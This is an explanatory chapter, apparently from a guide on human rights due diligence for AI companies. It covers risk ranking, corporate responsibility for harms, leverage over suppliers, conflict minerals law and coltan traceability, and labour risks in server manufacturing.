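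Neither the UN nor the OECD prescribes a formula for ranking risks. Suppose Larkfield scores four risks from 1 to 5 on likelihood and on each of the three severity factors, then multiplies the average severity score by the likelihood score. For scope, 1 means fewer than ten people, 2 fewer than 1,000 and 3 fewer than 100,000. For likelihood, 1 means a chance below 10% in the coming year and 5 a chance above 90%. All the numbers are illustrative.

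| Risk | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Likelihood | Simple score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling: 400 people who read violent text without support develop trauma | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 13.3 |
| Data centre: 50,000 residents have weak tap pressure on summer evenings | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10.0 |
| Minerals: 200 people do forced labour at a mine that supplies metal for the servers | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7.3 |
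| Use: the chatbot encourages a claimant in distress to attempt suicide | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.7 |

By this score, weak tap pressure matters more than forced labour and almost three times as much as a possible suicide. There are several reasons for this odd result:

- The average lets a low score on one part of severity cancel a high score on another. The suicide risk loses points because it would harm one person.
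- Multiplying by likelihood then allows a low chance to cancel a grave harm.
- The scores are only rankings, but the formula treats them as quantities. It implies that a death is 2.5 times as bad as weak tap pressure.

The United Nations rejects this way of ranking. Low probability does not offset very high severity, and "the severity of actual or potential risks must be the dominant factor". A company may delay addressing a possible harm mainly if it could still repair the harm later. It also must not weigh the cost of preventing a harm against the cost of being held to account for it.

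A better method is to rank each risk by its highest severity score and use likelihood only to break ties. The mine and the suicide risk then come first with a 5, the labelling next with a 4, and the water problem last with a 3. This is also crude, because it ranks a 20% chance of forced labour above trauma that is very likely. But Principle 24 of the Guiding Principles gives priority both to the most severe harms and to those that delay would make irremediable, and untreated trauma can become harder to treat. Larkfield should therefore start on the mine, the chatbot and the labelling together, and turn to the water problem when it has the capacity. If a drought threatened to cut off the residents' water, it should move that risk up.

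Even when severity comes first, likelihood can rule out far-fetched scenarios and help to order risks of similar severity. Without it, companies could chase remote disasters, since almost any product might conceivably kill someone. Estimates of likelihood need regular updating because the chance of harm depends on how many people use a product. Suppose Larkfield puts the yearly chance of the suicide case at 5%. If it sold the chatbot to ten times as many similar cities and the risk in each conversation stayed the same, the chance would rise to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even with no change to the model.

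The OECD's position is looser than the UN's, because it treats a risk's significance as depending on both likelihood and severity. When one risk is grave but unlikely and another is mild but likely, it expects developers to monitor both and respond to whichever they consider more significant at the time. *Risks and opportunities from emerging technologies for human rights*, a short UN Global Compact guide for companies, also recommends ranking risks by severity and likelihood, without putting either first. A company could cite these texts to defend the simple score above. But the UN's reading is safer to follow, because the OECD describes its own standards as aligned with the Guiding Principles. The OECD also expects a company to show that its ranking is credible, and suggests publishing the reasons for it.

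### Cause, contribute and directly linked

The ranking tells a company what to work on first. What it should then do depends on its part in the harm.

| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Its own conduct is enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and repair any damage |
| Contributes | Its conduct produces the harm together with that of others, or leads or helps another party to cause it | Stop or prevent its own part, use leverage to reduce the rest, and help to repair the damage |
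| Directly linked | A business partner causes the harm in connection with the company's operations, products or services | Use leverage to make the partner act, and build more leverage if necessary |

The main practical difference between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it is that a company that is only directly linked does not have to provide a remedy, such as compensation. It may choose to, and it should press its partner to do so.

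The OECD illustrates each degree with a hypothetical case. In the first, Company V trains a generative AI model on public data and its users' private information without properly telling them. It also fails to stop private details from leaking into the model's answers. V causes the harm to privacy because it chose the data and controls the safeguards.

In the second example, Company X designs a tool that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages, and flags those who often criticise their employer. It sells the tool to Company A, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union-busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. Company A uses the tool to help choose whom to dismiss, targeting people it suspects of organising a union. The OECD concludes that X contributes to this harm because the tool's intended use was likely to harm people, X built in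 too few safeguards, and A's record made the harm more likely.

The OECD then considers a university that receives the same tool for a study of productivity, but also uses it to monitor its own staff without their informed consent. It finds that X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the stated use was harmless and the university was not an obvious risk. This is less convincing, because a university is also an employer, and it is easy to foresee that an employer with a staff monitoring tool might monitor its staff. In any case, X would be directly linked to the harm through its product, so it should use its leverage, for example by withholding updates until the monitoring stops.

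In the third case, graphic medical images harm the labellers' mental health. Their employer, Company B, has no system for hearing their concerns, and local law does little to protect them. Company Y buys B's dataset to develop a system that detects a form of skin cancer. According to the OECD, B causes the harm and Y is only directly linked to it. If Y keeps buying from B and does nothing, its linkage "may evolve into a contribution to the impact over time".

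### Does a low price make the buyer a contributor?

The OECD doesn't mention what Y paid, what deadline it set or what it knew about B, and these facts could change the answer. Suppose Y orders labels for 100,000 images at 4 cents each, and each image takes a minute. B receives $4,000 for about 1,670 hours of work, or $2.40 an hour. That has to cover wages, supervisors and software, and leaves almost nothing for counselling. If Y then cuts the deadline from ten working days to five without raising the price, B must double its team from 21 labellers to 42 or have the same people work 16 hours a day.

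There is a strong argument that Y contributes to the harm from the start, because its terms make decent work impossible. The OECD says that a company contributes if it gives another an incentive to cause harm. It also asks companies to address any of their purchasing practices, including how they acquire datasets, that stop suppliers from behaving responsibly. The UN's 2012 guide gives examples of companies accused of contributing to harm, including one that changes its requirements at the last minute without adjusting deadlines and prices, which pushes suppliers to breach labour standards. By contrast, its example of a buyer that is only linked to a supplier's use of child or bonded labour specifies that the buyer put no pressure on the supplier, "intended or unintended".

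The counterargument is that B runs its own business and could have refused the order, asked for more money or limited how many graphic images each person sees. Buyers rarely know a vendor's costs, and a low price may reflect low local wages or efficient software. The OECD also says that a contribution must be substantial, and Y may be one of fifty customers. If every customer that paid a low price counted as a contributor, the vendor might feel less responsible for its own workers. The UN's example also describes an accusation rather than a finding.

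Banks had a similar argument about lending in 2017. That January, the Thun Group, an informal group of large banks, published a paper on how the Guiding Principles apply to corporate and investment banking. The group argued that banks generally cause or contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as how they treat employees. On this view, if a borrower harmed people, the bank would at most be directly linked to the harm, so it would not owe them a remedy.

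John Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles, rejected this in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper* (2017), which describes a continuum between contribution and linkage. Where a case falls depends on how far a company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it knew or should have known about the harm, and how good its efforts were to reduce it. In his example, a bank makes a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. If the bank neither investigates thoroughly nor sets strict conditions, it contributes to any harm that follows, even though the loan was not for a particular prison. BankTrack's *Leading banks under fire for misrepresenting human rights responsibilities* (2017) reports that the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights and more than 30 civil society organisations also objected.

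The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) then gave advice at the request of BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks. The advice supports parts of both arguments about Company Y. In support of the buyer, OHCHR said that a business relationship alone does not normally create an incentive to do harm, and that a specific action or decision must do so. It also said that contribution depends on what a company did, not on whether harm occurred, so a bank that takes reasonable steps does not become a contributor merely because a client harms someone anyway.

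But the same advice makes contribution easier to establish in other ways. A bank may be contributing if it advises a client to cut costs even though this significantly raises the risk to local livelihoods. It may also be contributing if it finances a project with clear risks of forced displacement that it knew or should have known about, and does nothing to make the client prevent them. Poor due diligence counts against a bank because it can lead the bank to miss such risks. The OECD's word "substantial" does not give buyers much protection either. The Guiding Principles do not contain that requirement, and OHCHR suggests it excludes only trivial or minor effects, which would not make the harm more likely anyway.

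The banks softened their position in 2017. At a meeting that June, their representatives accepted that their own activities could contribute to harm, but considered this rare when providing financial services, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report of the Thun Group of Banks' annual meeting*. In their revised paper that December, the banks acknowledged that they could contribute through finance "in exceptional circumstances". Critics quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society groups raise concerns about Thun Group's update to discussion paper* welcomed the change but objected that the banks still treated contribution as an exception.

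BankTrack's *Banks and human rights* cites the Dakota Access Pipeline, which seventeen large banks financed without the consent of the indigenous people affected. The banks could have known the route before they completed the financing. The dispute over whether banks can contribute to harm also hurt people seeking compensation. *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy*, a commentary on the debate, argues that the banks' paper drew attention back to that question and away from how banks might repair the harm.

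The comparison with banks supports the labellers' case. OHCHR notes that many of its points would also apply to a bank's suppliers, and a company that orders data has more influence over the work than a lender usually does, because it sets the price, deadline and content. However, OHCHR's advice is not binding, and nobody has settled exactly where linkage ends.

Company Y's responsibility depends largely on whether it ordered the labels or bought a finished dataset. If B's workers had already labelled the images, Y's payment could not have caused their trauma, and the OECD is right to treat a first purchase as linkage. Repeat orders reward B for working in the same way, which is why linkage can become contribution. If Y commissioned the work on the terms above, it is a contributor from the first order, provided it knew or should have known that the money could not cover safe conditions. A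 company that chose graphic images and could do the same calculation would find it hard to deny this. If Y paid enough for counselling, required B to provide it and checked, but B secretly kept the money, Y is only directly linked.

### Using leverage

A company has more leverage over a partner if it accounts for a large share of the partner's business, has useful terms in its contract, can offer future orders or training, or can bring in other companies or the government. Larkfield might buy 30% of a small data vendor's output but account for less than a thousandth of its compute provider's sales. It can then expect the vendor to make changes, but the provider to do little more than answer its questions.

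A company can have a responsibility even when it has little leverage. OHCHR advises that a bank can be involved in a harm whether or not it has leverage over the client. Leverage affects only what a company can do about the harm.

The OECD's suggestions include raising the matter with a partner's senior managers, linking long-term contracts and future orders to better conditions, and warning that the company may end the relationship. Contract terms can help, but a clause that requires counselling adds little to a contract that pays $2.40 an hour. The UN guide also cautions that human rights terms mean little without reasonable evidence that the other side is willing and able to meet them.

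A company's leverage over its customers depends on how it delivers its product. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can limit or suspend a customer's access at any time. A developer that sells software for customers to run themselves can still withhold updates and technical support. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download gives up most of this control, so it needs to assess the risks before the release.

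Small buyers can also act together. Three developers that use the same vendor might jointly ask it to limit its workers' exposure to violent material. Competition law applies to such cooperation, but the OECD says credible initiatives on responsible business will typically not breach it. It recommends being open about the arrangement and asking the competition authority if in doubt. Agreeing on health standards is probably safer than agreeing on what to pay.

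### Checking control points

Control points are places in a supply chain where a few companies deal, directly or indirectly, with many others and are, or soon will be, subject to regulation and audits. Smelters are control points for minerals. For AI, the OECD names chip manufacturers, foundation models (large models on which others build products) and very large online platforms. A company can check whether the companies at these points carry out proper due diligence instead of examining every company beyond them. Larkfield might ask its compute provider how the provider examines its hardware suppliers, since Larkfield cannot realistically visit their factories.

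The OECD says only that this provides "some comfort", and there are good reasons for caution. Firms with many customers and few rivals are also the hardest to influence. The OECD argues partly that regulators already oversee such firms, citing the CSDDD, but companies do not have to comply with that directive until 2029. Checking control points is a poor way to learn about data work, because there are many data vendors and a foundation model developer might have a thorough safety process but know little about its subcontractors' labellers. Larkfield should therefore use control points for hardware and examine its two data vendors directly.

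### Leaving, or staying with a supplier that nobody can replace

If a partner continues to cause harm, a company can stay while the partner carries out a plan to improve, suspend the relationship or end it. Ending it is a last resort, for cases where attempts to reduce the harm have failed or are not feasible, or where the harm is too severe. The OECD often prefers staying if improvement is realistic. If Larkfield suddenly dropped its vendor, 400 labellers could lose their income and still have no treatment. Before leaving, Larkfield should consult the labellers and give the vendor notice and a clear list of the changes that would persuade it to stay.

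Under the UN guide, Larkfield should take steps to end its relationship with a replaceable vendor if it has leverage but its efforts fail. If it has no leverage and cannot gain any, it should at least consider leaving. The choice is harder with a "crucial" supplier, one that is essential and has no reasonable alternative.

A supplier can be inconvenient to replace without being crucial. Data vendors are rarely crucial, because there are many of them. Compute providers are harder to classify because, although there are several large ones, moving a trained model and its customers can be slow and expensive. Makers of the most advanced chips are the most likely to be crucial, and the OECD accepts that some chip manufacturers and developers of general-purpose AI are difficult or impossible to leave.

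A company that cannot leave a supplier should report the problem internally, continue to monitor the supplier and revisit its decision when circumstances change. The OECD adds that the company may benefit from explaining publicly why it is staying, what it is doing to reduce the harm and how it will monitor the supplier. The Guiding Principles are firmer and expect any company that stays to be able to show its efforts to reduce the harm. A developer that says it has no choice but to buy a certain chip should therefore be able to show when it last raised the problem, how the manufacturer responded and whether it has looked for another source since.

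If a potential partner has a record of abuse, the UN advises a company to first assess whether the relationship would give it enough leverage to prevent further abuse, and to secure that leverage in the contract. If the leverage would be too weak or the risk is too high, the company should not enter the relationship. The contract should also allow the company to exit, since OHCHR notes that banks are sometimes legally unable to end a relationship on human rights grounds.

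## Minerals, chips and servers

One risk on Larkfield's list was forced labour at a mine that supplies metal for its servers. Larkfield will probably never learn which mine. Its compute provider buys servers from an assembler, which buys thousands of parts from companies that buy their metal from smelters. Due diligence rules for minerals are older than those for any other part of the AI supply chain, so there is more evidence on whether they work.

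### What goes into a server

| Material | Where it goes | Do the conflict minerals laws cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tantalum | Small capacitors that steady the power on circuit boards; a thin barrier around the copper wiring inside chips | Yes |
| Tin | Solder that joins chips to boards | Yes |
| Tungsten | Tiny plugs that connect transistors to the wiring above them | Yes |
| Gold | Plating on connectors and contacts | Yes |
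| Cobalt | Backup batteries; linings around the wiring in some advanced chips | No |
| Copper | Chip wiring, circuit boards, power cables, cooling plates | No |
| Rare earths | Magnets in fans and hard disks; powder for polishing silicon wafers | No |

*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* cites an estimate by Berthelot and colleagues that a generative AI service requires as much metal and minerals in one year as producing 5,659 smartphones. Almost all of this goes into users' devices and ordinary web servers, so a company that examines only its AI processors will miss most of it.

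### One tonne of coltan

Tantalum comes from coltan, an ore that miners in eastern Congo mostly dig by hand. Nobody has publicly traced a single bag of coltan from a Congolese mine to a server, but UN experts, journalists and the campaign group Global Witness have described each stage of the journey.

Rubaya, a coltan-mining area in North Kivu, produces about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, has controlled the mines since April 2024. The UN estimates that they earn M23 about $800,000 a month, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Amazon responds to allegations linking the company to conflict coltan* (2026). The harms linked to this coltan therefore go beyond forced labour, because the mines help fund an armed group. The UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) describes M23 rounding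 up men and boys in the areas it holds and forcing them to join.

Legal exports from the region rely on a "bag and tag" system. Someone at an approved mine bags the ore with an identifying tag, which should stay with it until export. Ore from M23's mines is not eligible, so smugglers take it over the border into Rwanda, often at night, to give it a false origin. Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking* reports that UN experts found 195 tonnes of smuggled minerals crossed in the last week of March 2025 alone. Dealers then mix the ore with Rwandan production and sell it as Rwandan. Losing the origin at this point does the most damage, because all the later paperwork will repeat the false one.

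The tonne then goes to an exporter. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) identifies seven companies that shipped 85% of Rwanda's coltan and concludes from interviews with smugglers that at least five of the seven buy conflict coltan. UN experts had already named one exporter, Boss Mining Solution, which exported at least 150 tonnes worth $6.6 million in 2024. At that price, about $44 a kilo, this tonne would be worth $44,000. The company's operator, Eddy Habimana, told Reuters that everything it buys complies with international guidelines.

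Middlemen sell the ore to smelters in China and Kazakhstan. Each sale adds a company that knows only what the last seller wrote down. The smelter mixes ore from many sources and extracts the tantalum chemically. If it processes a tonne of ore from Rubaya with 19 tonnes of similar ore from elsewhere, a twentieth of the metal in the batch comes from Rubaya, and nobody can separate it from the rest.

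A component maker turns the metal into capacitors, often buying from several smelters. Once a capacitor is in a server, the buyer can usually get only a list of smelters that might have supplied the metal. The list may be too long, because some suppliers report every smelter they use for any product.

Global Witness concludes that conflict coltan may have reached Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, among others. The caution is justified because the group's evidence is strongest between the mine and the exporter and weakest after the smelter, where mixing makes it impossible to prove whether any one product contains conflict coltan. A company doing due diligence has good reason to act even without that proof if a smelter in its supply chain buys from an exporter that credible investigators have linked to M23.

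### The five steps and the smelter

The standard for this work is the OECD's separate guidance on minerals from conflict-affected and high-risk areas, now in its third edition (2016). It has five steps:

1. Set up strong management systems.
2. Identify and assess risks in the supply chain.
3. Design and carry out a response to those risks.
4. Have independent auditors check the due diligence of smelters and refiners.
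5. Report on due diligence every year.

The guidance applies to all minerals, with extra instructions for the four conflict minerals. Unlike the OECD's general approach, it has no separate step for remedy, and it calls for companies to suspend or end a supplier relationship immediately, rather than as a last resort, where there is a reasonable risk that the supplier supports an armed group.

Companies on either side of the smelter have different due diligence tasks. Those between the mine and the smelter should trace the ore and find out what happens at the mines and along the roads. Those after the smelter, such as chip designers and server makers, should find out which smelters they depend on and check those smelters' due diligence. This division is sensible because smelters are the control points for minerals. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office,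 describes smelters and refiners as a "choke point".

A server maker sends its suppliers a standard questionnaire, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, to collect the names of smelters. It then compares those names with the list of smelters that have passed an audit under the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry programme. The auditors rely partly on traceability records from the region. If those records are false, every check can be done properly and still give the wrong result.

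That seems to have happened with Rwandan coltan. The Business and Human Rights Centre reports that all eight smelters that process it had passed RMI audits, none of which detected the link to M23. Some buyers still cited the audits in their replies to Global Witness. *Conflict coltan from Congo linked to Sony, Microsoft, Nvidia supply chains* reports that Ericsson said the smelters in question met RMI requirements but promised to review the cases. Samsung gave a similar reason for having no concerns about one Chinese smelter. Because the allegation was that the audits had failed, passing them could not disprove it.

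ITSCI, the region's main tagging scheme, denies responsibility for the growth in Rwandan exports. In 2025 it recorded 6,646 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten exports from Rwanda, half of the 13,295 tonnes in the Rwandan central bank's figures. The tantalum exports ITSCI recorded fell by 13% that year, while those in the central bank's figures rose by 9%. ITSCI concludes that the increase must have gone through companies and tagging systems outside its own.

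This is good evidence about the increase, but it doesn't show that the bags with ITSCI tags contained no smuggled ore, because smuggled ore can replace Rwandan ore without changing the total. ITSCI accepts that the risk of fraud is high. It has suspended six exporters, some of which the UN experts also named, and stopped giving tags to several mining companies that were using more than one tagging service without proper controls. A company with two sets of tags for one mine can have spare tags, which can be used on smuggled ore.

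A cloud company that takes this seriously should therefore ask its smelters for more than a certificate. It could ask which Rwandan exporters they buy from, whether anyone has compared each mine's tagged tonnage with what it can plausibly produce, and what they changed after the UN named certain exporters. Smelters often treat their sources as commercial secrets, and some audit programmes publish only risk categories or a combined list of countries, so buyers may need to act together to get answers.

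### Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law of 2010, ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to make companies disclose their use of conflict minerals. The SEC adopted its rule in 2012, and companies filed their first disclosures in 2014. The rule covers companies that report to the SEC and manufacture products or contract with others to make them, if one of the four metals is necessary to the product or its production.

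Such a company must first make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" into whether the metals came from Congo or a country bordering it, or from scrap. The SEC does not prescribe a method but expects an honest effort. If the company has reason to think that they came from the region and not from scrap, it must carry out due diligence on their source and on whether they benefited armed groups. It reports the results publicly on Form SD, and adds a longer conflict minerals report if due diligence has not ruled the region out. The law does not forbid a company to buy metal that helps finance a war and only requires it to report this, as Michael Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*.

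The original rule also required companies to describe products as not "found to be 'DRC conflict free'" where that was the case. (DRC stands for the Democratic Republic of the Congo.) Business groups sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court held that forcing a company to describe its products this way violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The court upheld most of the rule, but the decision had wider effects than its narrow holding suggests:

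- SEC staff told companies that they no longer had to label their products, and that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. Only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 included an audit.
- In April 2017, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that skipped the due diligence part of the form and filed only the origin inquiry.

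The 2017 staff statement doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce the full rule. But Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* reports no notable regulatory change since then. The due diligence duty therefore remains law, although SEC staff have not pressed for its enforcement for over nine years.

The rule may not last. APA Engineering's *U.S. Introduces Bill to Repeal Conflict Minerals Disclosure Rules* describes a House bill, H.R. 7085, that would repeal section 1502. In June 2026, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, waive or revise the requirements. They argue that the rule has driven American companies out of Central Africa, left the region to China and made companies spend an estimated $709 million and six million staff hours. The cost estimate comes from a 2015 press report,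 so it is a poor guide to what filing costs now that companies have standard questionnaires.

The President can waive the rule temporarily on national security grounds. Ending it is harder, because the act requires that armed groups no longer be directly involved in and benefiting from the minerals trade. Armed groups still profit from that trade, although the committee's leaders point to the 2025 peace accords between Congo and Rwanda. UN experts found that neither the Congolese army nor M23 and its Rwandan backers had kept to the peace terms, Newsday reported in July 2026.

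### Does a cloud company that designs its own chips have to file?

Nvidia has to file under the SEC's conflict minerals rule because it contracts with manufacturers such as TSMC to make the products it sells. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips and have other companies make them. Designing a chip gives a company a great deal of influence over what goes into it, so these companies meet the SEC's test for contracting to manufacture.

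It is harder to say whether a chip that stays in its designer's own data centre is a "product". SEC staff said in 2013 that equipment a company has made to provide a service, and keeps, does not count. On this reading, a cloud company has to report on chips it sells but not on chips whose processing power it rents out. The guidance does not bind the SEC and was written before cloud companies designed AI chips in large numbers, but it is probably the best available.

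Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft file conflict minerals disclosures anyway, because they sell phones, speakers or laptops. A filing is evidence about servers only if it covers them. Private companies do not have to file unless they report to the SEC for some other reason, so OpenAI could design its own chips without having to disclose anything about the tantalum in them.

### The EU regulation and the uncovered minerals

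The EU's conflict minerals law, Regulation 2017/821, has applied since January 2021. It covers the same four metals from conflict-affected and high-risk areas worldwide, and it requires disclosure and due diligence on the OECD model, including third-party audits. But it binds only importers of ores and raw metals above set yearly volumes, such as 5 tonnes of tin ore, 100 tonnes of tantalum ore or 100 kilos of gold. An importer of the single tonne from Rubaya would be far below the limit for tantalum ore.

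The regulation also does not apply to finished goods. A company that ships 10,000 servers from Taiwan to a data centre in Frankfurt imports a lot of tin and gold but no ore or raw metal, so it has no duties under the regulation. National authorities check importers. If they find a breach, the regulation requires them to notify the importer of what it must fix, but leaves any further penalty to member states. *De Rubaya à Bruxelles, la filière opaque du coltan étiqueté « Rwanda »* reports that Amnesty International has challenged the EU over the traceability of its minerals, using Rubaya's coltan as the example.

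Neither law covers cobalt, copper or rare earths. Both laws grew out of concern about armed groups, but the main dangers in Congo's southern cobalt belt are child labour and collapsing tunnels. The US act lets the Secretary of State add any mineral that finances conflict in the region, but cobalt doesn't fit that description well. Only 42 of the companies that filed in 2023 mentioned due diligence on cobalt. Rare earths would be a better candidate for a wider law, because much of the world's supply of the heavy rare earths comes from northern Myanmar, where an armed group seized the main mining district in 2024. The EU regulation leaves them out, and the US act covers only Central Africa.

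The EU's battery regulation will require due diligence on cobalt, lithium, nickel and graphite from August 2027, which should cover a data centre's backup batteries but not the cobalt in its chips. The CSDDD isn't limited to particular minerals, so the largest companies will have to consider all of them from 2029. Until then, a company that wants to check its copper supply chain can follow the OECD's minerals guidance voluntarily.

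### What companies learned from filing

GAO reviewed a random sample of 100 filings from 2023, so its estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. An estimated 97% of companies had made an origin inquiry, and 47% of those companies found that their minerals might have come from the region.

After due diligence, 62% of companies could not determine where their minerals came from. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) reported 67% for the 2015 filings, so the share did not clearly improve over eight years. Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of those said the minerals had not. These answers probably don't represent the whole market, because companies with clean supply chains find it easiest to reach a conclusion, and a company with doubts has little reason to resolve them in public.

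About 42% of the companies that sent questionnaires to their suppliers did not get answers from all of them, and a similar share of filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose slightly. Mergers caused part of the decline, and some companies may also have stopped filing because they no longer expected the SEC to act.

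Filing has had some benefits. Companies and industry experts told GAO that the rule made firms look into their supply chains and press smelters to accept audits. Some companies have dropped smelters that would not comply.

### Did the law reduce violence?

Congress wanted to cut off armed groups' income, so the harder test is whether the law made eastern Congo safer. GAO ran a statistical analysis, and four academic studies, by Parker and Vadheim (2017), Stoop and colleagues (2018), Bloem (2023) and Baik and colleagues (2024), looked at similar questions. The basic method is to compare territories where the law should have mattered most with those where it should have mattered less, before and after it passed in July 2010. If violence rose faster in the more exposed territories, the law may have contributed.

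| Study | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | Up to 2012, armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians, and battles moved towards gold areas |
| Stoop and colleagues | In territories with an average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% |
| Bloem | The probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016, and the workforce at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines fell by 42% to 51% |
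| Baik and colleagues | After filing began in 2014, conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely around gold mines |
| GAO | From 2004 to 2022, no reduction in violence, and a spread of violence in gold territories |

GAO estimated that the monthly chance of a violent event in an average exposed territory with gold mines was 43% to 95% higher than before the law. Its models control for anything fixed about a territory, such as its geography, and for anything that affected all territories in the same month, such as an election. They also control for mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence nearby.

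The studies suggest two mechanisms. Armed groups had good reason to move to gold, because it is easier to smuggle than the other three minerals and most of Congo's gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the SEC rule does not cover. Groups that lost their income from a mine may also have turned to robbing the people around it. Bloem adds that miners who lost their jobs had more reason to join a militia.

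There is strong evidence that the law failed to reduce violence, but the evidence that it increased violence is weaker because other events may have contributed. Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and GAO used the ban to help classify territories as exposed. Its estimates therefore combine the effects of the American disclosure rule and the Congolese ban, although the ban may itself have been a response to the law. M23's first rebellion, during which it captured the capital of North Kivu in 2012, also affected exposed territories. The SEC disagreed with some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results.

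Research on traceability has found more encouraging but modest results. In a 2020 study, households in mining areas with tagging schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers than households in areas without them, but they didn't report feeling safer.

Since then, M23 has undone much of the progress. It took Rubaya in 2024, and Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) reports that UN experts called the contamination of the region's mineral supply chain that followed the largest on record. By late 2025, M23 also controlled nearly half of South Kivu's tin and tantalum ore production and over two thirds of its tungsten ore production, according to the UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Tags were designed for a region with scattered militias and a functioning state, and they work much less well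 when a rebel army runs the district, collects the taxes and has a friendly government across the border.

The House committee's leaders quote GAO's finding on violence as a reason to end the rule. But most of the damage these studies found dates from the early years, when buyers left the region, and repeal would not undo it. Repeal would also remove one of the main reasons smelters accept audits. Some smelters have already left the audit programmes, arguing that many of their direct customers do not have to file. A better reform would give companies credit for buying responsibly from the region and put more pressure on smelters and gold refiners, who know more about the minerals' origins than companies later in the supply chain.

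### Congo's complaints against Apple

In December 2024, lawyers for the Congolese government filed criminal complaints against Apple subsidiaries in France and Belgium, accusing them of using minerals looted from Congo. The alleged offences included covering up war crimes, handling stolen goods and misleading consumers about how clean the supply chain was.

Apple strongly disputed the claims. It said it had told its suppliers, as fighting worsened that year, that their smelters and refiners must stop buying the four metals from Congo and Rwanda. The company said it feared that auditors and certification schemes could no longer do the due diligence it required. Paris prosecutors dropped the French complaint in early 2025 for lack of evidence. Congo's lawyers said a Belgian investigating judge had taken up the other complaint.

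Apple's answer is better than those of companies that merely cite an audit, and it follows the OECD's rule on armed groups. But telling suppliers to stop doesn't prove that they did. The Business and Human Rights Centre (2026) reports that Apple did not answer when Global Witness asked how it could avoid Congolese and Rwandan coltan if smelters usually mix ore from different places. Apple also did not explain why its 2024 report to the SEC stopped listing the processors in its supply chain. Without that list, outsiders can't check whether suppliers followed the instruction.

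The instruction also harms miners who did nothing wrong. Those in parts of Congo and Rwanda that M23 doesn't control lose a buyer too, which is why ITSCI warns against a general embargo. Apple said it had increased its support for organisations that help communities in the region, which is useful but does not replace a miner's income.

Ecofin Agency's *Global Witness Investigation Traces M23-Linked Coltan* (2026) presents Global Witness's findings as support for Congo's case. The findings make the factual background more credible, but a criminal case usually also needs proof of what a company knew. Because smelters mix minerals from different sources, every company further down the supply chain can say it did not know where its minerals came from.

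### The people who build the hardware

Factory workers face different risks from miners, and recruitment debt is one of the most serious. Electronics plants in Taiwan and Malaysia employ many migrants from countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Nepal. A worker may borrow heavily to pay an agent for the job, and then be unable to leave a bad employer until she has repaid the loan. If the employer also keeps her passport, the situation can amount to forced labour.

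In 2014, the labour rights group Verité published a study based on interviews with 501 electronics workers in Malaysia and judged that 28% of them were in forced labour. The study is old and covers electronics generally, so its figure can't be taken as the rate for AI servers today. Much less public research exists on server plants than on phone factories.

In Taiwan, whose companies build most of the world's AI servers, a factory can obey the law and still leave workers in debt. The rules have long allowed brokers to charge a migrant worker a monthly service fee of up to NT$1,800 in the first year, NT$1,700 in the second and NT$1,500 in the third, a total of NT$60,000 (about $1,900). This is in addition to any fees she paid in her home country. Under the code of the Responsible Business Alliance, the electronics industry's standards body, workers should not pay such fees at all.

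Employers could afford to pay the brokers themselves instead of leaving migrant workers to pay them. Suppose a plant employs 1,000 migrants and builds 10,000 AI servers a year. Paying the brokers would cost the employer about $650,000 a year, or $65 a server, and each server can sell for more than $200,000.

Workers in chip plants are at risk from the solvents and toxic gases they handle. After years of campaigning by the families of workers with leukaemia and other diseases, Samsung apologised in 2018 and agreed to pay up to 150 million won (about $130,000) for each case. It is difficult to prove that a particular chemical caused a particular cancer, partly because chipmakers often treat their chemicals as trade secrets. Buyers should therefore ask about exposure records before anyone falls ill.

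Large cloud companies have far more leverage over server manufacturers than over mines. They often order custom servers directly from manufacturers such as Quanta or Foxconn, set the specifications and deadlines, and buy a large share of what the plant makes. A sudden order for a new generation of chips can lead to weeks of excessive overtime. A buyer whose deadlines make this unavoidable may be contributing to the harm, as may the buyer that pays its data vendor $2.40 an hour, too little for the vendor to afford counselling. Larkfield can at least ask its provider which plants it uses and who pays the recruitment fees.

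### Stopping goods at the border

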